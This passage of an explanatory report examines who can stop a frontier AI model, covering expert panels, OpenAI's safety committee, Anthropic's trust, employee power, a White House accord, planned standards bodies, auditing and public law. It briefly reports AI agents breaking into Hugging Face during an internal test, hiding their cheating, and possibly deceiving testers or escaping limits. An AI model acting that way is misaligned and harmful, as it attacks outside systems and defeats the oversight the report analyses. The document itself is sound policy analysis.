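A panel can still make useful claims despite such disagreement. It can establish what happened at Hugging Face, because a sceptic and a pessimist can read the same records. It can report the range of estimates and the reasoning behind them. It can also say that nobody has shown a method to be reliable, which is compatible with both the sceptic's and the pessimist's forecasts. The UN panel's brief mostly stays within these limits and adds that uncertainty about losing control is not evidence that control will last. A panel cannot honestly give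 a single probability of catastrophe and present it as the scientific view.

### A narrow community?

In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argued that much of AI safety expertise came from overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. (Effective altruism tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to future generations.) They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities both recruited people and produced knowledge, so that members' moral convictions and technical claims reinforced each other.

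The study of 22 people gives this criticism some support. All the worried participants were specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were general forecasters. Specialists may worry because they know more. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to become specialists, so a panel of specialists may overstate how worried informed people are in general.

The UN panel's membership does not fit the description well. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, whereas participants in the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks came mostly from North America and Europe. The UN panel includes Ressa, the British psychologist Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Nationality slightly overstates the panel's variety, since the Iranian, Latvian and Senegalese members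 have all held posts at American universities.

Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2025 International AI Safety Report. When the two bodies agree, their findings are therefore not fully independent.

Defenders of the field can reply that close ties among the people making a claim don't make it false. Small scientific fields are usually close-knit, and real incidents now support warnings that agents might deceive their testers or escape their limits. Critics have their own commitments, and company scientists have money at stake. This reply works for claims that others can check, such as whether agents hid their cheating, but less well for an estimated 20% chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check and which depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement.

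Other critics think the UN panel has different faults. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) accuses it of losing sight of the people behind the technology, though he thinks it sensibly identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the UN's approach would strengthen the concentration of power that the panel warns about. A more varied membership would not by itself address either criticism.

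The members would still have no evidence of their own. For the September brief, they relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and METR's investigation, for which OpenAI had controlled access and redactions. The UN panel has no power to demand a company's records. The EU's panel can ask the Commission to demand them under Article 91 of the AI Act, but the Commission may refuse.

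## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

Expert panels can warn about a model, but stopping it usually falls to someone at the company that built it. An engineer can end a test, a chief executive can postpone a launch, and directors can replace the chief executive. Stopping a model is harder when the chief executive wants to release it and others in the company consider it too dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body some power to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. They count only three for-profit companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: these two and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

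By that count, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such guardians. Under ordinary company law, shareholders elect directors, who oversee the managers. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so nobody in the company could overrule him for long. Elon Musk similarly controls xAI. Google DeepMind's leaders can hold back a model, but its parent company, Alphabet, can overrule them.

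### OpenAI's committee and its Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit business, which the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and in October 2025 they let a different plan go ahead. Under that plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

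Delaware had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general.

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require OpenAI to reduce a risk. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

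The committee's power over training is less clear. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a broad reading of its approval right would let it stop a training run. But release is the only thing the memorandum expressly allows it to halt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a power limited to release would not have stopped them.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional information they get about safety. This is generous access for someone who isn't a director of the company, but it still depends on what managers tell the directors.

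On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation alone appoints those directors and can remove them, so it could in principle replace a board that refused to stop a model.

OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, but they do not let either attorney general halt a model.

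In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. They thought the most important gain was the directors' duty to put the mission first on safety issues.

Fried is more doubtful. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to make sure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board, but the others would still be supervising themselves.

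### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety concerns. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and had the legal power to dismiss him. But Gioino recounts that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board reinstated Altman within days. The directors most concerned with safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left the company.

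Fried concludes that the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He has the benefit of hindsight, but he is right that a board's power is limited, because directors who dismiss a chief executive cannot make engineers work for the replacement. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much of the same research while the board controlled a nearly empty company.

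But the episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a model. The directors removed a person, gave the staff little explanation, and did not publicly identify any model as too dangerous to release. Stopping one release because of a documented fault would be a much smaller demand on employees, and they might well accept it.

Investors may still fight a narrower decision, as they did at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion in the following months. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its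 ice cream businesses. Stopping a leading AI model could cost investors far more than this dispute did.

OpenAI's rules have improved since 2023 in at least one practical way, because the safety committee can stop a product without dismissing anyone. The directors can also answer angry shareholders better, because they have a duty to ignore profit on safety questions. But employees can still leave, and investors can still withhold money. Fried thinks that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California's attorney general could refuse, since neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

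### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They designed a different check for their own company, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors and the public do not vote for them.

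The trustees can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the company planned for those directors to become a majority of the board within four years. To block a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to learn of the plan, then persuade or replace the directors they had elected, who would in turn have to outvote the rest of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves. This process could easily take longer than the release, whereas OpenAI's committee could halt a release with a single decision.

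Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under earlier versions of its safety policy, the company also gave them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it.

In early October 2026, the trustees could fill four of the board's seven seats, but loops found that one of the four had been vacant since May. If the three directors they had elected had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally have broken the tie. Directors do not necessarily vote in blocs, but the vacancy could have decided a close vote on safety.

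Anthropic then sold shares to the public under a new division of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters or remove the Trust's directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported when trading began on 19 November.

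Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can choose three of the seven directors of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

It is harder to establish who can overrule the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, because the details were unpublished, Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was still not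 public in early October 2026.

Fried considers the failsafe a strength because trustees who fear removal will not push investors too far. That may make the arrangement last longer. But the trustees would be most useful when stopping a model is very expensive, which is also when investors would be most likely to remove them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October papers that the founders and the employees, who hold a class of shares with limited votes, can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees are fairly safe from outside investors but not from the people they are supposed to supervise.

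The founders' power can end. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

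The first trustees' backgrounds give him some support. The trustees included the heads of a global health organisation and a policy research institute, and only one, Paul Christiano, ran an organisation devoted to making AI systems safe. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be very good at questioning managers, but they would need help to judge whether a technical test was sound.

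### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for models with dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that continue, without making anyone safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this description of the problem. Mowshowitz finds a similar view in the share-offering papers, where Anthropic supports an industry-wide slowdown but not slowing down alone.

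Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. A rule that depends on having a lead also works badly if everyone adopts it, because no company would have to stop in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut short their tests. The old promise had a different weakness, since Anthropic could withdraw it.

Anthropic's finances would also make a long pause difficult. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months for purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. The company had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford to stop for some months, but probably not for several years. It has also warned investors that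 its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

### What employees can do

OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision in 2023 with no formal right to do so. In principle, employees could use the same collective power to stop a model. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier AI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to The AI Report, a newsletter.

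Some of these people presumably could have slowed work at their own companies, yet they appealed to a government. This fits the argument that no company can safely slow down alone. But a letter to a government puts much less pressure on an employer than nearly all its staff threatening to resign.

Individual employees have even less power. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although he said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A public resignation draws attention to a danger, but it also leaves the company with one fewer critic who has access to its models.

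California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who warn about a model but does not give them the power to stop it. A developer may not punish staff who manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees mostly have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

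Rosenbacke and colleagues want people who say no at an AI lab to be protected like workers on a Toyota assembly line, where anyone can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. Giving everyone at an AI lab that power could let one mistaken employee interrupt months of work, but staff who supervise dangerous tests seem like good candidates for it. That power might not have been enough for OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, who also needed a rule for when to stop.

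### Can the companies show that a stop works?

The table compares the bodies meant to check management at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Unclear" means the companies' documents and the commentary on them do not settle the point.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | It is a committee of the Foundation's board | Altman selected the current members, according to Fried | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees; trustees elect their successors |
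| Duty owed to | OpenAI's mission alone, on safety and security | The nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries | Anthropic's public purpose, in balance with stockholders and affected people |
| Information seen | The chair sees what the company's board regularly sees, and any further safety information it receives | Directors who sit on both boards see the company's board papers | Notice of certain major actions |
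| Power to stop | Can halt a release; power over training is less clear | Can replace the company's directors | Can replace a majority of directors |
| Power ever used | Unclear, including for Astra | Dismissed Altman in 2023, then took him back | Has elected directors; untested under pressure as of June 2026, according to Fried |
| Removable by | Unclear | Unclear | Trustees vote on successors each year; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz |

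Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test of such arrangements. A company that claims somebody can say no should name a person who has that authority and give the date when the arrangement took effect. It should publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Somebody must also have used the authority or tested it under independent observation. If neither has happened, the company should admit it.

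OpenAI meets part of this test. Kolter is a named person, and the committee's authority dates from September 2024, when the nonprofit's board granted it. California confirmed that authority a year later. But the test requires an individual who answers for the decision, and Kolter only chairs a group. The memorandum requires yearly public reports on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, but it does not require a count of the models that the committee reviewed, changed or stopped. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 but did not say who made the decision, so the pause is not evidence that the committee's power works.

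Anthropic's trustees are also publicly named, but none of them decides whether to release a model. They elect directors, but the number they elect does not show how often those directors challenge management or how often the challenges succeed.

One objection to the test is that a person who knows the public will blame them for a disaster may refuse too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a person to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They would therefore have reviewers judge whether the decision-maker considered the evidence and answered warnings, not simply whether the result was good. This is sensible, though reviewers who know that a disaster happened may find it hard to judge the decision fairly.

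A company could test its ability to stop a model without waiting for an emergency. OpenAI's committee, for example, could order a surprise hold on a minor release while outside observers timed how long staff took to comply. This would show whether a stop order worked, but not whether the committee would issue one when billions of dollars were at stake.

### How far the case for boards goes

Boards can act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI took a day to announce its concerns about Astra, and a parliament could hardly have scheduled a debate in that time. But directors can act quickly only if they hear about a problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

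Directors can also see confidential test results and question the people who built a model. An outside body would need broad access rights to learn as much. However, directors depend on managers for most of what they learn, and Gioino reports that former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had misled them. Kolter's right to attend board meetings would help little if managers misled the whole board.

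The argument from legal responsibility is that directors can be held to their duties, while an outside adviser who gives bad advice may lose nothing. But Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that, under ordinary company law, only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors. A hospital attacked by AI agents could seek damages from the company, but it could not force the directors to give more weight to the hospital's safety. The attorneys general partly fill this gap at OpenAI because they can act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

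Even damages might not help much after a catastrophe. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the company could insure against, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times Australia.

Speed, inside knowledge and ownership are therefore better reasons to let a board stop a model on its own authority than to let it release one.

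## Do outside auditors and industry bodies make company decisions more legitimate?

An outside auditor could give a company's directors, and perhaps the public, information that doesn't come from its managers. In autumn 2026 the leading developers promised several kinds of outside checking. How much each adds depends on who pays the auditor, who picks it, who sets the standard, who sees the report and what happens after a bad finding.

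### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually get little time with a model. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to check the most powerful systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with access much like an employee's, who can follow a model through training instead of testing it shortly before release.

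Resident evaluators would help with decisions made long before a launch. When OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June despite an alert, a resident evaluator with access to the alert could have argued for stopping the evaluation, but could not have ordered it. A company that invites evaluators in can also limit what they publish, as OpenAI could when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

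Auditors who work inside a company for a long time can become too deferential to it. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and in 2009 a review by David Beim, a finance professor, for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had grown too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had legal authority, which auditors invited in by an AI company do not. Money is a smaller problem for some evaluators. METR, for example, has in the past refused payment from the developers it tests.

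### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
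2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that "morally binding" was Trump's own phrase. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the Accord has no test for who counts as independent, no audit method, no duty to publish the audit, and no rule on what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint a common auditor. Each company can therefore hire its own.

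After a meeting on 3 December, the White House added deadlines, announcing that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

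Political pressure may partly substitute for a penalty. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead a White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But this pressure depends on what the president wants. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

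### The planned Standards Authority

The idea of an industry standards body goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Under the design described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Industry would fund the body, the US government would back it, and most of its board would be independent technical experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

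李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected to new AI rules. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already talking before Amodei's appeal in September. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

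The group is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As far as reliable reporting shows, they had neither launched it nor named a leader by early December. People discussed for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, but 李 notes that the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

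Two of the possible scientific advisers show how few people have the right expertise. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might need the Authority's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, so he would advise a body that sets standards for two companies he has helped to oversee.

The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support third-party testing before release, spell out how labs should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The companies have not decided who may join or whether the Authority would run tests itself. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The standards could apply to them later if their models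 became capable enough, and the Authority would set that threshold. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

### Licensed verifiers

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a different bargain in 2025, in which a government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from some lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Supporters now usually call such bodies independent verification organisations.

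Verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless verifier's licence, and every developer that verifier had certified would lose the legal protection. A developer would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient verifier, provided it thought the government was likely to notice the leniency.

Two California bills included parts of this idea. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate the private bodies and would have given certified developers some protection in injury cases. AB 1405 would have required the auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill became law in 2025.

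The legal protection is the most doubtful part of the bargain. If a certified model helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital might find it harder to win damages because a body that the developer chose had certified the model. The hospital would have lost part of its legal standing in a deal it had no part in. A legislature can make such trades on behalf of its citizens, but it should get much more safety in return.

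The table compares the four arrangements with FINRA. "Open" means that no settled rule is public.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the standard | Who sees the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Varies by agreement | The developer | The developer | The developer; publication depends on the agreement | The developer decides |
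| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company, until signatories agree on common standards | The board committee; no duty to publish | The committee should see that the company fixes it; no penalty |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Open; the Authority would certify auditors | The Authority | Open | Open |
| Licensed verifiers | Developers, through fees | The developer, from a licensed list | The verifier, under its licence | The verifier; wider access depends on the law | Loss of certificate and legal protection |
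| FINRA | Member firms | FINRA uses its own examiners | FINRA, with a public agency's approval | FINRA and the agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with a right of appeal |

### Does it matter who picks the auditor?

The best evidence on this question comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. When other teams measured again, the true figure was 59%.

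For half of the plants, the researchers drew the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and re-measured some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. An AI model's intentions are also much harder to check than a chimney's emissions. Still, auditors in the ordinary system reported falsely even though they were outsiders.

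A company can benefit from choosing its auditor even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company can commission all three and show its board only the best report, it will have a clean one to show about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If it has to publish all three, the fault stays hidden less than 1% of the time (0.2³). Publication matters at least as much as independence here, but the Accord does not require publication.

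### How far the FINRA comparison holds

Like FINRA, the planned Authority would be private and funded by the industry it oversees. But much of FINRA's authority comes from outside the industry. Congress authorized associations of this kind in 1938. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of its rules, usually after inviting public comment. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC could review the decision.

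Without government oversight, the Authority would have none of this. A lab that disliked a standard could presumably leave, and a developer that the Authority treated unfairly would have no public body to hear its case. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can afford to lose one, but if the Authority relied on three founders for most of its money, it could hardly afford to expel any of them.

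Hassabis's original version was closer to FINRA, because it had Washington's backing and would in time have become compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a regulator on this model was viable and effective. Two months later the companies were planning to do without the most important one. (Even the full design can fail. FINRA and the SEC both oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage while he ran an enormous fraud.)

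### Expertise, incumbents and antitrust

Supporters of industry bodies have a good practical case. Testing frontier models takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Detailed laws can also become obsolete before they take effect, while engineers can revise a standard in weeks. The Accord's signatories agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, and few legislatures could act that quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's government testers also offer their knowledge to an industry-wide effort and say they do not want to impose requirements.

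Critics reply that companies should not police themselves. Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs India's software industry association, calls voluntary measures necessary but "woefully insufficient" in Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He points to medicines and aviation, where strong regulators raised safety without ending innovation. This objection is compatible with the case for expertise, since a regulator can use industry's experts without letting them decide what the rules are for.

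Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and who gets to take part. Cohere's later conduct supports that account. In November it joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories accept some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed.

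Common rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. If a full audit cost $20 million, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, which solves much of this problem for small firms but not for mid-sized ones that reach the frontier. Open models raise a harder question, because a company that has published its models could not comply with a rule that developers must be able to shut down a dangerous model. Companies that run their models on their own computers could easily comply. The rule might be right, but the companies that would gain from it are poor judges of whether it is.

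American antitrust law prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against its harm to competition, and they closely examine how the members adopted it. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to attend a meeting of a private fire safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the main steel company had no immunity from an antitrust claim, although the subject was safety.

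An agreement to test for biological risks would probably survive antitrust scrutiny. An agreement to delay releases is riskier, because courts treat promises among rivals to restrict supply much more severely. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the joint slowdown that Anthropic prefers to stopping alone. The FTC's chairman may be sympathetic to a plan that his own task force encourages, but a rival could still sue.

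Public supervision would help here too. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off two Texas brokers' telephone links without a hearing, a decision the SEC had no power to review. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. Congress could also exempt safety agreements on certain conditions, such as public comment and seats for developers of open models.

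Neither supporters nor critics in the industry offer much to the people who bear the risk. TechCentral describes Hassabis's board as including experts, companies, government and open-source developers. Government members could represent the American public, but not people in other countries. The Hindustan Times column warns that India may have to accept other countries' standards without being able to test the models or the standards itself.

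### When the company defines the acceptable risk

Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose its rules tolerate attacks on outside systems in up to 5% of test runs, and an honest auditor finds them in 3%. The auditor can truthfully give the company a clean report. A hospital that the company's model might attack could reasonably want a limit of 1 run in 10,000, but it has no way to say so through the audit.

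Independent testing improves a company's decision process, especially if the auditor publishes its findings. It makes false safety claims riskier for the company and warnings harder for directors to overlook. In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, it adds throughput legitimacy, and perhaps some output legitimacy if it prevents accidents. It adds hardly any input legitimacy, because the people at risk have no more influence over the risk limit than before.

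In Gujarat, a public authority had set the pollution limit, so auditors who measured accurately could tell whether a factory had broken a rule made on the public's behalf. Auditors of AI companies could do the same if a legislature or regulator set the limit. Until then, they could at least publish the company's own limit beside their results and estimate the risk to people outside the company that remains when a model passes.

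## What do regulators and legislatures decide?

Auditors could hold AI companies to a public limit on risk if a legislature or regulator set one, but most countries are still far from doing that. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI at the end of August. Most had done fairly well at creating institutions, but fewer than 30% of the 24 (at most seven) had stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and the same was true of reporting incidents.

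### What public law entitles people to

When a legislature leaves a decision to an agency, it normally passes a statute saying what the agency may decide and what it must consider. People who have no vote on the decision can then take part in other ways. The American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires an agency that wants to make a binding rule to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and explain the final rule, including its response to important objections.

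Courts can enforce that entitlement. In 1981 the American road safety agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1983, partly because the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. The judges let the agency decide how safe cars should be but required it to give reasons for its decision.

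British law places no general duty on public bodies to consult. But a body that does consult must do so while it can still change its mind, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider their responses.

A person who wants to challenge a decision in court also needs legal standing. American federal courts require an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and others who feared government surveillance of their calls lacked standing, because the harm they feared depended on the choices of several independent people. The danger that criminals will misuse a model seems similar, since it also depends on other people's choices.

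A small probability of harm is sometimes enough for a court to hear a challenge. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, given an estimate that the rule would raise each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them could expect to get cancer. The imagined release discussed earlier, with 10 expected American deaths a year, would give each American about a 1 in 425,000 risk of death over 80 years, so a group of the same size could expect to lose one member. By the court's reasoning, that group might be allowed to sue, but only if the judges trusted an estimate that AI experts would dispute.

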